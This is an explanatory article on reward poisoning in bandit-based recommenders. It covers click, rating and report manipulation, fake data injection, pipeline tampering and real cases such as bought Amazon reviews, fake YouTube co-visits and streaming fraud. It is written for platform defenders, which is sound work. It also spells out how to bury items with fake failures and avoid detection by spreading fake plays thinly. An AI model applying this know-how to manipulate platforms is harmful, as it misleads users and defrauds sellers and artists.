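# Reward poisoning in recommender systems and online platforms that learn from their users

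## How platforms learn from user behaviour, and what it means to poison the reward

Reward poisoning is the deliberate corruption of the feedback that an automated system learns from. On online platforms, this feedback comes from users in the form of clicks, star ratings, minutes of video watched, or votes on which of two answers reads better. News pages, shops, advertising systems and some chat assistants use these signals to choose what to show the next visitor. Someone who can send false signals can therefore influence what other visitors see without access to the platform's software.

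Most of the theory treats the platform as a bandit algorithm, which repeatedly picks one option, learns only that option's reward, and has to balance trying options against using the best one so far. The name comes from a gambler who faces a row of slot machines ("one-armed bandits") that look identical but pay out differently (Slivkins, 2019, *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits*).

### The loop

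Suppose a news page has room for one story, and the platform has two candidate headlines for it. Headline A has a click rate of 0.10, so on average ten of every hundred readers who see it click. Headline B has a click rate of 0.08. The platform does not know these rates and can learn them only by showing the headlines to readers.

The page shows a reader one headline, and the server logs her response. Software turns the log entry into a reward, the number the platform uses to measure the headline's success. In this example, the reward is 1 for a click and 0 for no click. The learner then updates its estimate for that headline, which in the simplest case is clicks divided by showings. The platform uses the new estimates to choose a headline for the next reader.

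Yahoo's front page is the classic published case. Li, Chu and colleagues (2010), in *A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation*, described much the same loop, except that their learner also used information about the reader. On a log of more than 33 million events, it got 12.5% more clicks than a standard bandit algorithm without that information. They stressed that the platform does not learn whether a reader would have clicked on an article it did not show.

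According to *Unbiased Offline Evaluation of Contextual-bandit-based News Article Recommendation Algorithms* (2010), Yahoo's system logged two types of event, a user's visit and a click on the story. Such a log has no entry for "did not click", so a reward of zero is inferred from a visit with no matching click. An attacker can therefore lower a headline's average reward with false visits, as well as raise it with false clicks.

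Platforms also differ in when they update. *Data Poisoning Attacks on Stochastic Bandits* (Liu and Shroff, 2019) considers both a news site that collects clicks all day and updates its learner at night, and a learner that updates after every visitor. Nightly updates give an operator some hours to inspect the day's records before they have any effect.

### Regret, and three ways to choose

The usual measure of a bandit algorithm is regret: the reward lost, over all rounds, compared with always choosing the best option. Slivkins writes it as the best average reward times the number of rounds T, minus the sum of the average rewards of the options actually chosen. With two headlines this comes down to

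R(T) = 0.02 × (number of readers who saw B),

since each showing of B gives up 0.10 − 0.08 of a click. A page that tossed a coin for every reader would lose 0.01 clicks per reader for ever. Its regret grows linearly. A good learner has sublinear regret, which means that R(T)/T shrinks towards zero as T grows, or in symbols R(T) = o(T). It still shows B now and then, but to a smaller and smaller share of readers.

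Epsilon-greedy is the simplest of the common rules. With probability ε the page picks a headline at random, and otherwise it picks the one with the highest average so far:

- with probability ε, choose uniformly among the K options;
- with probability 1 − ε, choose the option with the largest observed average.

If ε stays at 0.1 and A leads, 5% of readers still see B, and the page loses 1,000 clicks per million readers however long it runs. To get sublinear regret, the designer has to reduce ε over time. Slivkins shows that if ε shrinks roughly as t^(−1/3), where t is the number of rounds so far, regret grows roughly as t^(2/3). He criticizes the method because its schedule of experiments doesn't depend on their results.

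UCB, short for upper confidence bound, does use them. It gives every option a score made of its average reward plus a bonus for being little tried, and picks the highest score. Jun, Ma and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits*, use this form, which recurs through the literature on attacks:

score = average + 3σ√(log t / N)

Here N is the number of times the page has shown this headline, log is the natural logarithm, and σ is a bound on how widely single rewards scatter. For rewards of 0 or 1, the standard value of σ is 1/2, from Hoeffding's lemma (a general result about quantities confined to an interval), which makes the bonus 1.5√(log t / N). Slivkins points out that a headline can earn a high score because it has done well or because the page has hardly tried it, and both are reasons to show it.

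We can estimate how this affects the two headlines by holding each average at its true rate and finding when the two scores are equal.

| Readers so far | Readers who saw B | B's share | Clicks lost with UCB | Clicks lost by tossing a coin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 3,500 | 35% | 71 | 100 |
| 100,000 | 18,100 | 18% | 360 | 1,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 47,000 | 4.7% | 940 | 10,000 |
| 10,000,000 | 75,500 | 0.8% | 1,500 | 100,000 |

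In the long run the loss grows only logarithmically, in line with the bound Slivkins proves, which is proportional to log T divided by the gap between the options. But the gap here is small, and after 10,000 readers this version of UCB has barely begun to choose A more often.

Thompson sampling replaces the bonus with a random draw. For each headline the learner keeps S, the number of clicks, and F, the number of showings without a click. In the compact statement of *Further Optimal Regret Bounds for Thompson Sampling* (2012), each round goes:

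- for every option, draw θ from the distribution Beta(S + 1, F + 1);
- choose the option with the largest θ.

The Beta distribution is a curve over the possible click rates from 0 to 1. It peaks at the observed rate and narrows as data accumulate, so each draw is a plausible click rate given the data so far. *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (Russo, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) explains that, as a result, the learner picks each option with exactly the probability that it is the best one, given the data. If headlines A and B have each been shown 1,000 times, and A got 100 clicks and B got 80, then B has about a 6% chance of being the better headline, so about 6% of the next readers will see it. The tutorial lists Microsoft, Google, LinkedIn, Twitter, Netflix and Adobe among the companies that had used the method by 2017.

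### What counts as poisoning

Reward poisoning means deliberately corrupting recorded rewards, the data on how people responded, so that a learning system changes its choices. The attacker doesn't change the headlines or the algorithm, which still works as designed. The attacker may be an outsider with false accounts, a competitor, or someone with access to the platform's own data systems.

An attacker may want to promote an item, bury it, or spoil the service as a whole. The item to be promoted or buried is called the target item. Jun and colleagues, who write of promoting or obstructing an option, imagine someone who manipulates a news recommender so that readers of one political persuasion always see articles that reinforce their opinions, or never see a certain important one. A natural test of whether an attacker has spoiled the whole service is the one Liu and Shroff use, which is whether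 the attack forces linear regret on a learner that would otherwise have sublinear regret. With only two headlines, one attack achieves all three aims, because promoting B buries A and loses the page 20,000 clicks per million readers. In a large catalogue the aims are distinct, because promoting an item requires lifting it above every rival, whereas burying it takes only one rival that scores better.

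Honest noise is a different thing. Liu and Shroff write a genuine reward as the option's true average plus an error that is zero on average, and a poisoned one as that sum plus a further amount of the attacker's choosing. Errors of the first kind cancel out. After 10,000 showings A's observed rate will typically lie within 0.003 of 0.10. If someone deletes three in every ten of A's clicks, the observed rate settles at 0.07, below B's, and more readers only make the wrong answer look more certain. (Some honest errors do not cancel either: a misplaced button that collects accidental taps, a bug that logs clicks twice. They can do the same damage and need the same repair, but nobody intends them.)

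Changing taste is harder to tell apart from poisoning. A's click rate may fall because the story has gone stale, and Li and colleagues treated the fading value of old news as a basic part of their problem. In that case the low rewards accurately reflect what readers now want, and the learner should follow them. Russo and colleagues describe the usual remedies, which are to drop observations older than a cut-off or discount them gradually.

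These remedies help a learner respond quickly to real changes in what the public clicks, but they also make it respond quickly to false clicks. In one set of simulations, Russo and colleagues discount past observations by 1% per round, which gives the learner an effective memory of about 100 showings. If the page always shows a headline with a true click rate of 0.10, the learner's estimate is about 0.11, and ten false clicks in a row raise it to about 0.19. Adding the same ten clicks to 10,000 equally weighted showings would raise the estimate only from 0.100 to 0.101.

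A platform that steers its own users is not poisoning the reward either. Its operator may reward minutes of reading instead of clicks, give its own products a fixed advantage, or run a learner that slowly shifts what people like. Users may have good reason to object, but the recorded rewards are genuine responses and the operator has chosen what to do with them, so the dispute is over the platform's aims. An employee can still poison the reward, for example by secretly editing the click log to favour a friend's article.

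### Why it matters that the learner is online

A false record in an ordinary data set does harm once, and later data dilute it, but in an online learner it also changes which data the system collects later.

Suppose the news page runs epsilon-greedy with ε fixed at 0.1 and updates overnight. The day's log ends with 1,000 genuine showings of each headline, 100 clicks for A and 80 for B, plus 300 false visits that saw A and did not click. A's average is now 100/1,300, or 0.077. B now has the higher average, at 0.08, so the page shows A to 5% of readers instead of 95%. At its true click rate, A needs about 200 more genuine showings to climb back above 0.08. Collecting them takes about 4,000 visits, compared with 400 if the page always showed each headline to half its readers. The page loses only about 72 clicks over those 4,000 visits, so a single attack of this size is a nuisance. It becomes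 serious if the attacker keeps it up, or if the item is worth more than a headline.

The same lopsidedness exists without an attacker. In *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias*, Nie, Tian and colleagues (2017) proved that when a procedure favours options that have done well so far, the observed averages are too low in expectation for every option whose number of trials depends on its own results. The theorem also requires that an option that loses out does not influence the choice among the others, which is true of epsilon-greedy and UCB-type rules. An option with a lucky start gets more trials, which pull its average back down towards its true value, while one with an unlucky start gets few trials and stays underrated.

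In their smallest example, applied to the two headlines, the page shows each headline once, then shows a third reader whichever has the higher average click rate, with ties going to A. After three readers, the expected average is 0.096 for A, close to its true rate of 0.10, but only 0.047 for B, whose true rate is 0.08. B gets a second showing only if it drew a click and A did not, so a low early average for B tends to stay low.

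An attacker's fake negative feedback therefore tends to have a longer-lasting effect than fake positive feedback. Fake clicks on B lead the platform to show it to real readers, whose responses soon reveal its true value, but fake failures for A keep it away from the readers who could correct the error.

UCB partly corrects this, because its bonus for a neglected headline keeps growing until the page shows it again. But the bonus grows very slowly, and the attacks in *Practical Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits via Fake Data Injection* (Zeng, He and colleagues, 2025) rely on this. Suppose false records have pushed A's average 3σδ below a cautious lower estimate of B's rate, where the attacker chooses δ. A's bonus is 3σ√(log t / N), which covers that margin only once log t reaches N × δ². So with high probability the page does not show A again before round exp(N × δ²). Doubling N squares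 that round number, and false showings count towards N as much as genuine ones do, so a headline with a long history and an average pushed this low can stay hidden for longer than the page will exist.

### Two models of the attacker

In the earlier work, the attacker controls the channel between the world and the learner. In the model of Jun and colleagues, the attacker sees which option the learner chose and what reward it earned, then changes that reward before the learner receives it. They locate the risk in large platforms, where separate systems choose the item, collect the response and update the learner. An attacker can change rewards where the platform matches them to the items it showed, or where it sends the matched records to the learner. They define the attack cost as the total amount of reward changed.

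Zeng and colleagues object that platforms are rarely attacked this way. On a restaurant app, people can register false accounts and post reviews, but nobody can keep overwriting the ratings of thousands of real diners. Click fraud in advertising likewise adds interactions without changing genuine ones. In their model, fake data injection, the attacker can add false records but cannot change genuine ones. Each record names an item and a reward within the valid range, such as 0 or 1, or one to five stars, and the learner treats it like any other. The size of an attack is measured by the number of records added, or by the sum of their distances from the true averages. They argue that the older model gives the attacker too much control over each round and too little choice of items, since a fake user (an account or session that exists to influence the learner, not to express a customer's preference)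 can review any item, including ones the platform did not recommend.

On the first point, they are right about outsiders, but the older model still describes an intruder or a dishonest employee with access to the logs. Whether the second point holds depends on the platform. A reviewer can look up any restaurant and rate it, but a fake visitor to the two-headline page can respond only to the headline the page shows, and once A has fallen behind, few visitors, real or fake, will see it. An operator can check whether its product lets an attacker choose the item, and the answer affects how much harm a given number of fake users can do.

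An operator defending its platform starts with that check, tracing each reward to its source and finding where a false one could enter, because this determines which of the two models applies. It then uses documented cases to gauge the scale of the problem, and writes down which coordinated behaviour it will treat as manipulation, since logs don't record motives. Next, it estimates how much altered reward, or how many fake users, would redirect its particular learner, treating personalised recommenders separately from chat assistants that learn from votes. These estimates show how much corruption a replacement learner would have to tolerate, and whether that protection justifies the loss in ordinary performance. The operator plans detection and repair last, to deal with false rewards that still get through.

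## Finding where false interactions can enter

An operator can trace its rewards most reliably by working backwards from the number the learner reads to the people and programs that could have produced it. Starting from the buttons in the app turns up clicks and star ratings but misses paths that have no button. Google's recommendation service for online shops has several such paths. Google Cloud's *Record real-time user events* describes how a shop can send events from its own server or from code in the customer's browser, using an API key (a code that identifies the sending application). Google Cloud's *Import historical user events* describes bulk uploads of past events from storage. Outside companies can also have write access. Tealium's *Google Vertex AI Search for Commerce Connector Setup Guide* describes how a shop gives a data company's connector a private key, which lets the connector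 write events into the shop's behaviour records. A false record could therefore come from a visitor, an employee who can reach the storage folder, or someone who has broken into the data company's systems.

For each path, the operator writes down who can write to it, what they would have to do or risk to add a false record, how soon the record affects the ranking, and whether anyone can reverse it. Anyone who could obtain the credentials counts as having write access, including every visitor if the key is stored in the browser. The operator assesses the easiest method of adding a false record, which may require signing up, buying something or, for an employee, risking dismissal.

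Some platforms leave very little time to react. *Monolith* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2022) describes a ByteDance recommender that sends what it has learned to the live servers every few minutes. *Online Matching* (Yi, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2023) reports a median delay of 45 minutes, including viewing time, for a YouTube system that tries out new videos. Adding 20 minutes to that delay lowered the total reward from the videos on trial by 11.8%, and adding 40 minutes lowered it by 22.8%. A platform like this can hardly hold every reward for a day while someone checks it, though it could hold those from accounts it has little reason to trust.

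Deleting a false record doesn't undo its effect, because the learner has already updated on it. To undo the effect, the operator needs the raw events and a copy of the learner from before the attack, so that it can run the clean events through that copy. *Making Contextual Decisions with Low Technical Debt* (Agarwal, Bird and colleagues, 2016) describes Microsoft's Decision Service, which chose stories for the MSN home page. Its message queues can replay up to seven days of data, and after a failure the learner reloads its last saved model and continues from there. Monolith copies its training servers every day. Both arrangements are meant for recovering from crashes, but an attack may go unnoticed for weeks, so the operator should check how long it keeps old copies and events. Google Cloud also warns that permanently purging events may take hours or days, and advises listing the events first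 to test the filter.

### Channels open to outsiders

Software is the cheapest source of false interactions. *OAT-016 Skewing*, an entry in the non-profit OWASP Foundation's catalogue of automated threats, covers repeated clicks, page requests and form submissions that aim to change a metric, whether that metric is visible to users (such as likes and reviews) or hidden. Without an account, a program can produce clicks, views without clicks, and dwell time (the time a visitor spends on a page). With accounts, it can usually leave ratings too. These are all forms of fake data injection. The entry links skewing to two design faults that an operator can fix: not limiting how often someone can act, and not stopping people from repeating actions they should take only once, such as voting.

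The same catalogue treats account creation, stolen-password attacks and ad fraud as separate threats, as the contents list of EM360Tech's *OWASP Top 21 Automated Threats and How To Stop Them* (2024) shows. Someone has to connect them, because the accounts from odd sign-ups that one team notices in March may post the false ratings that another team notices in May.

Some automatic clicks don't come from an attacker. Security tools may click the links in an email to check them for malware, according to *Email Bot Clicks*, a help page from the marketing-software company Insider. A platform that uses newsletter clicks as a reward signal will record these clicks as interest.

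Click farms sell false signals. In the mid-2010s, The New Republic described a chain in which one business made accounts in bulk, a click farm bought them, and the farm's customers paid for likes, followers or views. A few farms employed a dozen or so people to work the accounts by hand, but most were smaller teams running software. The magazine visited a workshop that made accounts to order by age, sex and city, and these accounts passed Facebook's phone check. A verified number and a plausible profile are therefore weak evidence that a rating comes from a diner.

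This too is fake data injection, and on a ranked page a single fake record can mislead the platform about several products. Golrezaei, Manshadi and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Product Rankings Robust to Fake Users*, study shops where sellers hire fake users to click on a product, or to look at one without clicking. They assume that shoppers read down the list and stop at the first click, so a false click on the fifth product also counts as a rejection of the four above it.

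Bought reviews and orders corrupt ratings and purchase records, but they do not all fit one model. A restaurant that pays strangers to rate it, or has friends place orders, adds records that would not otherwise exist. If it instead offers a free dessert for five stars to a diner who would have given three, it raises a genuine customer's rating by two stars, which is closer to the older model of altered rewards. Orders look more convincing than clicks because they involve payment, but the restaurant may get most of the money back. If the platform takes a 20% commission, a restaurant that buys a $30 meal from itself loses $6, plus the cost of any food it prepares.

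A hijacked account comes with a real person's history. Whoever has the password can click, linger, rate and report, and can also order if the account has a stored card, so limits on new accounts do nothing here. An infected phone can add taps its owner never made. It could also change or suppress genuine ones before they leave the phone, so this channel fits both models. (False clicks also enter the history from which a personalised recommender predicts the owner's tastes, which is a separate problem from the reward.)

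Blocks and reports work as rewards if the learner counts them against an item. A group can coordinate them without fake accounts, and each complaint may be sincere, so the operator needs a rule for deciding which campaigns to treat as manipulation. False reports are fake data injection with the lowest possible reward. They can do more damage outside the learner, on platforms that automatically hide an item after a set number of reports.

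In advertising, the operator should list clicks and conversions separately. OWASP's *OAT-003 Ad Fraud* names website owners, competitors and vandals as the people who fake ad clicks and displays. A site owner who earns money per click gains from false clicks, while a competitor can make a rival's ad look unpopular by faking displays without clicks. A conversion is a purchase or sign-up that follows an ad. The advertiser's own website often reports it, so the reward comes from a party with an interest in the result. An advertiser could invent conversions so that the learner favours its ad, which is fake data injection. An advertiser that pays per conversion could fail to report real ones, which alters genuine rewards.

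### Tampering inside the pipeline

Someone with access to the platform's systems can change genuine rewards on a large scale, such as when the platform matches each reward to the item it showed. The Decision Service, for example, logs each choice of story under a unique key. The click arrives later by another route (on MSN, straight from the reader's browser), and a join service uses the key to match it to the choice.

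The key can also protect against outsiders. If the platform accepts a reward only with a key it issued, a fake user can respond only to items the platform has displayed, whereas the attacker in Zeng and colleagues' work can choose any item. A fake user can regain that choice through a search box if opening a search result also counts as a display. The platform's server should also set the reward's value. The Decision Service's web interface accepts whatever value is reported with the click, so an operator who copies that design and reports clicks from browsers is trusting every browser to send a 1 rather than some other number.

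A platform also needs a rule for duplicate reports. Microsoft's *Configure Personalizer learning loop* covers a similar commercial service, which the company scheduled for retirement on 1 October 2026. When one display received several rewards, customers could have the service add them up or keep only the earliest. With adding, ten copies of a click worth 1 produce a reward of 10. Keeping the earliest prevents this, but if a false report arrives first, the service ignores the true one.

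Stored rewards are open to tampering until the learner's next update. Ma, Jun and colleagues (2018), in *Data Poisoning Attacks in Contextual Bandits*, describe an intruder who breaks into a news site's back end at night and edits the day's rewards before the learner reads them. The intruder looks for the smallest edits that will make the site show a chosen article to a chosen kind of reader, so the totals may look normal. The edits may also change what other readers see, and Ma and colleagues suggest that defenders could detect the attack from these changes. Temporary stores need guarding as well as the main log. According to Microsoft's *responsible data and privacy*, Personalizer kept the details of each choice for up to 48 hours in a cache, where it matched them with rewards.

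An attacker can also change the item instead of the reward, which Liu and Lai call action poisoning in *Action Poisoning Attacks on Linear Contextual Bandits*. For example, the learner picks story A, but the attacker makes the page show story B, and the learner credits B's reward to A. Every reward is a genuine response, so checking reward values won't reveal the attack. The operator has to compare the item the learner chose with the item the page displayed. The same error occurs without an attacker. MSN's editors sometimes lock a story in place, and Agarwal and colleagues say that typical systems then log the editors' story instead of the learner's choice.

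The list should also include settings. When someone changed Personalizer's default reward or how long it waited for rewards, the service reset the model and retrained it on the last two days of data. Anyone with access to those settings could therefore change the reward assigned to an ignored item. Even a change made without any intent to manipulate the model would have given false clicks from those two days far more weight than before.

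### Late and missing rewards

Most clicks come within seconds, but a diner may order hours after seeing a restaurant, and Monolith has to allow for shoppers who take days to buy. Because a system can't wait indefinitely for feedback, the Decision Service waits a fixed time after displaying an item, ten minutes on MSN, then assigns a default reward, such as 0, if the item has not been clicked. Agarwal and colleagues use the same wait for every item because stories that attract fast clicks would otherwise look better than they are.

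If the default reward is zero, an attacker can lower an item's average by blocking messages, without writing any false data. Blocking three in ten of the messages that report headline A's clicks has the same effect as deleting those clicks from the log. A fault can also lower averages. If the server that receives clicks fails for an hour, every story on show gets zeros, and a story published in that hour has no other record. The list of paths therefore needs an entry for "no message arrived", and the operator should track the share of each item's displays that end in the default. The operator should also keep rewards that arrive late. Personalizer logged rewards that missed the deadline but didn't learn from them, so they could still be counted.

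Waiting longer before the learner counts a purchase as a reward improves security, because a refund or a rejected card can cancel the reward in that time.

### Why new items are most exposed

False records have more effect when there are few genuine ones. If a restaurant averages 4.4 stars across 20 ratings, three false one-star ratings bring its average below 4.0. With 400 ratings, it would take 54 false ones.

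Learners also tend to try new items first. The YouTube system gives a video with no data an infinite bonus, so it goes first. The system uses at most 2% of traffic to try out new videos, then uses the resulting estimates to choose which of them to put forward for everyone else. It makes that choice without the bonus, so a video with a falsely bad start isn't tried again on that larger audience. The video also leaves the trial pool after some days, though YouTube's other methods may still find it.

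Yi and colleagues frequently reshuffle the trial traffic, which helps protect it. If an attacker's 1,000 sessions are assigned at random, about 20 land in the 2% of traffic used for the trial, and they carry no more weight there than the attacker's share of all traffic. That weight could be up to fifty times larger if the attacker could get all 1,000 sessions into the trial.

Fake feedback that makes a product look bad early on can also keep it low on a ranked page. In an example from Golrezaei and colleagues, real shoppers look only at the top product, so once early fake users have pushed the better product into second place, it gets hardly any genuine feedback.

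False records may arrive before the item is in the catalogue. According to Google Cloud's *About user events*, the service does not train on events for missing products, but can join them to the product later. Google Cloud's *Manage user events* describes the command for doing this once the shop has added the product. This is useful when a catalogue lags behind sales, but an operator should check who sent the events before joining them.

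An attacker who can only edit stored rewards has the opposite problem, because a new item has no rewards to edit. Ma and colleagues prove that no change to past rewards will reliably put the target first for a given reader if some rival has a larger bonus and neither item has any history relevant to that reader.

### Five signals in a restaurant app

A fictional restaurant app learns from clicks, dwell time, star ratings, orders and reports. Anyone can browse without an account and search for any restaurant. An attacker can therefore choose which restaurant to target, which makes fake data injection possible through all five signals. Rating or reporting a restaurant requires an account but no order. The app learns from clicks and dwell time every 15 minutes, and from ratings and orders at night. Five reports hide a restaurant until a staff member reviews it.

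| Exposure | Signal | Who can write it | Cheapest false record | Time until it affects the ranking | Can the app reverse it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Report | Anyone with an account | One sign-up | Immediate at the fifth report | Staff can restore the listing, but not the lost trade |
| 2 | Click | Anyone | Almost free | 15 minutes | Hard, because browsing records carry no account |
| 3 | Dwell time | Anyone | A session held open for some minutes | 15 minutes | Hard, for the same reason |
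| 4 | Star rating | Anyone with an account | One sign-up | Overnight | Yes, by deleting the account's ratings and recalculating |
| 5 | Order | Anyone who pays | $6 on a $30 meal, for a restaurant buying from itself | Overnight | Partly, because refunds do not cancel the reward |

This ranking is a judgement. Clicks would come first on cost alone, but it may take hundreds of them to outweigh real customers, while five accounts can hide any restaurant by reporting it, without involving the learner. Ratings cost as much as reports but rank lower because the app can trace them and has until nightfall to do so. Orders come last only while the learner gives them a moderate weight. If one order counted as much as a thousand clicks, it might be good value at $6.

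The app could have someone review a report before it hides a restaurant, which would move reports well down the table. It could also require an order before a rating, so that a false rating would cost the price of a meal instead of just requiring a sign-up. That rule shouldn't apply to reports, because it would block a neighbour who has seen rats but never ordered. With both changes, clicks would be the most exposed signal for most restaurants. For a restaurant in its first week, the operator should put ratings at the top of the table, since three false ones can be enough to push it far down the rankings.

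## What documented cases show about scale and effect

Evidence from real platforms can show that false interactions occurred, that they changed what the algorithm displayed, or that they harmed users or sellers. These are separate findings. A platform may record ten thousand false clicks and discard them all before its learner updates. False clicks that do reach the learner may reorder a page without doing much harm. Someone can also steal millions with false plays even if no recommendations change.

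Most public cases establish only that false interactions occurred, but three establish more. *The Market for Fake Reviews* (He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio, 2021) tracked Amazon products whose sellers were buying reviews. *Fake Co-visitation Injection Attacks to Recommender Systems* (Yang, Gong and Cai, 2017) describes an experiment that sent false visits to five live websites. US prosecutors won a conviction against Michael Smith, a North Carolina musician, over false plays on music streaming services.

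| Case | Did false interactions occur? | Did they change what the algorithm showed? | Did users or sellers lose by it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bought reviews on Amazon | Yes | Probably. Products rose in search results, but their sellers also advertised more | Probably. Customers' ratings fell afterwards |
| False visits to five websites | Yes, the researchers made them | Yes, as seen from outside | Not shown |
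| Streaming fraud | Yes, Smith pleaded guilty | Not shown | Yes, about $8.1 million in royalties |

### Bought reviews on Amazon

Sherry He and colleagues sent research assistants into private Facebook groups where sellers offered refunds in return for five-star reviews. Between October 2019 and June 2020, the assistants recorded about 1,500 products whose sellers were recruiting reviewers, and noted when the recruiting began and ended. The team then tracked each product's ratings, sales rank and place in Amazon's search results, with 2,714 competing products for comparison. Most research on fake reviews has to infer which ones are fake, but this team had seen the sellers' written requests for them.

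Few of these products were new, although new items are the easiest to manipulate. Only 94 were in their first month on Amazon when the recruiting began. The median product already had 45 reviews, and the average rating was 4.4 stars, compared with 4.2 for competing products, though earlier campaigns may have inflated the higher average. An operator that watched only new listings would have missed nearly all of these products.

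Once recruiting began, the number of reviews per week nearly doubled. The average rating of incoming reviews rose by about 0.11 stars but returned to its old level within two to four weeks. Search position improved more and for longer. It rose by about a third, equivalent to a move from 30th place to 20th, and most of that gain remained two months after recruiting stopped.

Amazon eventually deleted about 43% of all reviews on these products, but the median deletion came 53 days after the review appeared, and the median campaign lasted six days. He et al. infer from the products' lasting search positions that Amazon did not penalise the sellers in its search rankings.

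It is less certain that the reviews caused the rise in search results. In the same weeks the sellers bought more sponsored listings and cut their prices slightly. Each fake review also came with a purchase, which Amazon records as a sale. Any of these, or the genuine sales that followed, could have raised the products' ranking.

The evidence on sales is better, thanks to an accident of timing. In mid-March 2020 Amazon deleted reviews on an unusually large scale, and 74 products whose sellers began recruiting around then gained few reviews from it. He and colleagues used them as a control group for 1,307 products whose sellers began at other times. Sales rank is a number that falls as sales rise. It went up by about 22% for the control group and down by about 16% for the others, which leaves the others about 31% lower than if they had followed the control group. (The paper gives 45.5%, which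 is the same gap as a percentage of the lower number.)

The control group is small, and its sellers were recruiting just as the pandemic disrupted American shopping. When He and colleagues repeated the analysis as if the purge had happened four weeks earlier or later, the difference between the groups disappeared. This supports the purge as the cause, though it can't rule out another cause specific to March.

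The paper also works out when a fake review pays for itself. If the seller refunds the reviewer in full and Amazon takes 8% of each sale, the number of extra genuine sales needed is

(1.175 − λ) / (λ − 0.08)

where λ is the share of the price left after the cost of making the product. The 1.175 is the full price plus sales tax, the payment fee and Amazon's commission. Take a $25 product that costs $15 to make, so that λ is 0.4. One fake review costs the seller about $19, each extra sale brings in $8, and the review pays for itself after 2.4 sales. If the product costs $20 to make, it takes 8.1 sales. At a given price, then, fake reviews are a better investment for the seller of the cheaper and probably worse product.

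These sums also show the limits of accepting ratings only from buyers. A seller who refunds a reviewer has already received most of the price from Amazon. A rival who buys someone else's product to leave a one-star review recovers nothing, so He and colleagues expect few fake negative reviews on Amazon. In the restaurant app, the same rule would deter rivals more than restaurants that order from themselves. A purchase also doesn't prove that a review is sincere. On Amazon, 98% of the deleted reviews carried the "verified purchase" label, as did 96% of those that stayed up.

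After sellers stopped recruiting fake reviewers, one-star reviews made up a growing share of new reviews. Part of that rise came from the loss of fake five-star reviews, which had diluted the complaints. But average ratings also fell below where they were when the recruiting began. For products that had been on Amazon for less than 60 days when the recruiting began, one-star reviews made up more than 20% of new reviews two months after it ended.

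Sherry He and colleagues conclude that mostly low-quality products used fake reviews and that customers were worse off, though they concede that a star rating doesn't directly measure what a customer lost. Some economists had argued instead that fake reviews might work like advertising, helping good new products get noticed. Rival sellers must have lost too, since a product that moves up a list pushes others down, but these figures don't show how much.

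### False visits to live recommenders

Yang and colleagues tested the systems behind lists such as "People who viewed this also viewed". These are not bandit algorithms, because they do not deliberately try out uncertain options, but they learn from behaviour that anyone can fake. The system counts a co-visit whenever someone looks at two items in the same session. In the version that Google described for YouTube, it then scores each pair of items:

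similarity = co-visits / (visits to one item × visits to the other)

The items most similar to the one on screen fill the list.

Dividing co-visits by total visits stops popular items from appearing everywhere, but it also makes obscure items easy to promote. A video with 500 visits needs five co-visits with the video being watched to get the same score as a video with 10,000 visits and 100 co-visits. YouTube limited the problem by excluding videos with very few views.

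Researchers chose 40 items at random on each of YouTube, eBay, Amazon, Yelp and LinkedIn, and spent three weeks trying to add half of them to other items' recommendation lists and remove the other half from such lists. They used one server, which on YouTube made about 2,400 fake co-visits (visits to two items by the same user) every twelve hours. On average, each promoted video entered the lists of more than 200 other videos, and over half of the attempts succeeded. Promoted restaurants on Yelp appeared beside more than 20 others, and promoted LinkedIn profiles gained about 15 appearances.

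To test whether personal recommendations would also change, the team set up 25 YouTube accounts to act as victims, so that no real viewer was targeted. As the number of false co-visits rose, the promoted video appeared in the top ten recommendations for more of these accounts.

Burying an item took more false co-visits than promoting one. One better-scoring rival is enough to bury an item only if the page has a single slot. An item stays in a list of nine videos until enough others overtake it, and the attacker has to promote each of them. Which aim takes fewer false co-visits therefore depends on how many slots the page has.

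This study is the clearest evidence that outsiders can change what a live system shows. The lists changed 24 to 48 hours after the false visits, so operators had a day or two to catch them. The researchers could see only the lists, not the records behind them. On Amazon, they excluded items whose lists switched to a version based on purchases, so their result there covers only items that kept the weaker lists based on visits. They did not try to manipulate purchase-based lists, because each false record would have required a purchase.

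The experiment also does not show how many people saw the promoted videos. Each one entered the recommendation lists of other videos that together had more than 600,000 views, but those views came before it was added. Yang and colleagues kept the tests small and reported them to the companies, so large losses were unlikely.

The systems have also changed. Google had already described a newer YouTube recommender based on deep learning, and Yang and colleagues said it was unclear whether their attack would work on it. Their observation that attacks work better when popularity is visible may still hold. Attempts on eBay, which did not show how often people had viewed an item, failed more often than attempts on YouTube, which did. The two sites differ in many other ways, but a simulation gave a similar result. When the researchers replaced exact view counts with ranges 2,000 wide, the number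 of users the attack could reach fell by about 40%.

### Streaming fraud

Smith's case has the firmest evidence of financial loss. From 2017 to 2024 he used software to play hundreds of thousands of AI-generated songs on services including Spotify and YouTube Music, and collected the royalties. He pleaded guilty in March 2026 to conspiracy to commit wire fraud. On 6 October 2026 a federal judge in New York sentenced him to 18 months in prison and two years of supervised release, according to WFAE's *NC man receives 18-month sentence in first-ever music stream fraud case* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *American jailed for commanding 10,000 bots to stream his own AI-generated songs* gives the forfeiture as $8,091,843.64. A headline from the time of the charges, Neumeister's *A musician siphoned $10 million in royalties after using AI* (2024), gives a larger sum.

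According to prosecutors, Smith's accounts played his songs 80.9 million times through YouTube Music family plans in April 2023, while Taylor Swift's whole catalogue had 9.3 million plays through such plans. The comparison leaves out every other kind of subscription and every other service, so it doesn't support headlines suggesting that he outstreamed her overall. The accounts were still unusually active. Smith ran at most about 10,000 of them, so those on YouTube Music family plans averaged at least about 270 plays a day each. At three minutes a song, that is more than 13 hours of music a day.

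Individual songs looked much less suspicious. Smith realised that a high count on a single track would alert the services, and he wrote to associates in 2018 that he needed a lot of content with few streams each, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *How did this man outstream Taylor Swift on YouTube Music?* An operator that checks only for sudden jumps in an item's popularity can therefore miss a very large number of false interactions.

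The loss arose because services divide a pool of money according to each track's share of all plays. Suppose the pool is $1 million and listeners play 100 million songs, so each play earns one cent. Adding ten million false plays reduces that to 0.91 cents and sends about $91,000 to the person who made them. Smith's lawyers argued that the harm to each artist was negligible. Spreading the loss over a great many people and seven years may have made each share negligible, but it did not reduce the total.

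None of this required a recommender to make a mistake. The reported evidence is about payments, and the plays were divided among so many songs that they probably did not push any one song far up a popularity ranking. If a service trained its recommender on those plays, the recommender may have learned something false from them, but this could be confirmed only from the service's own records.

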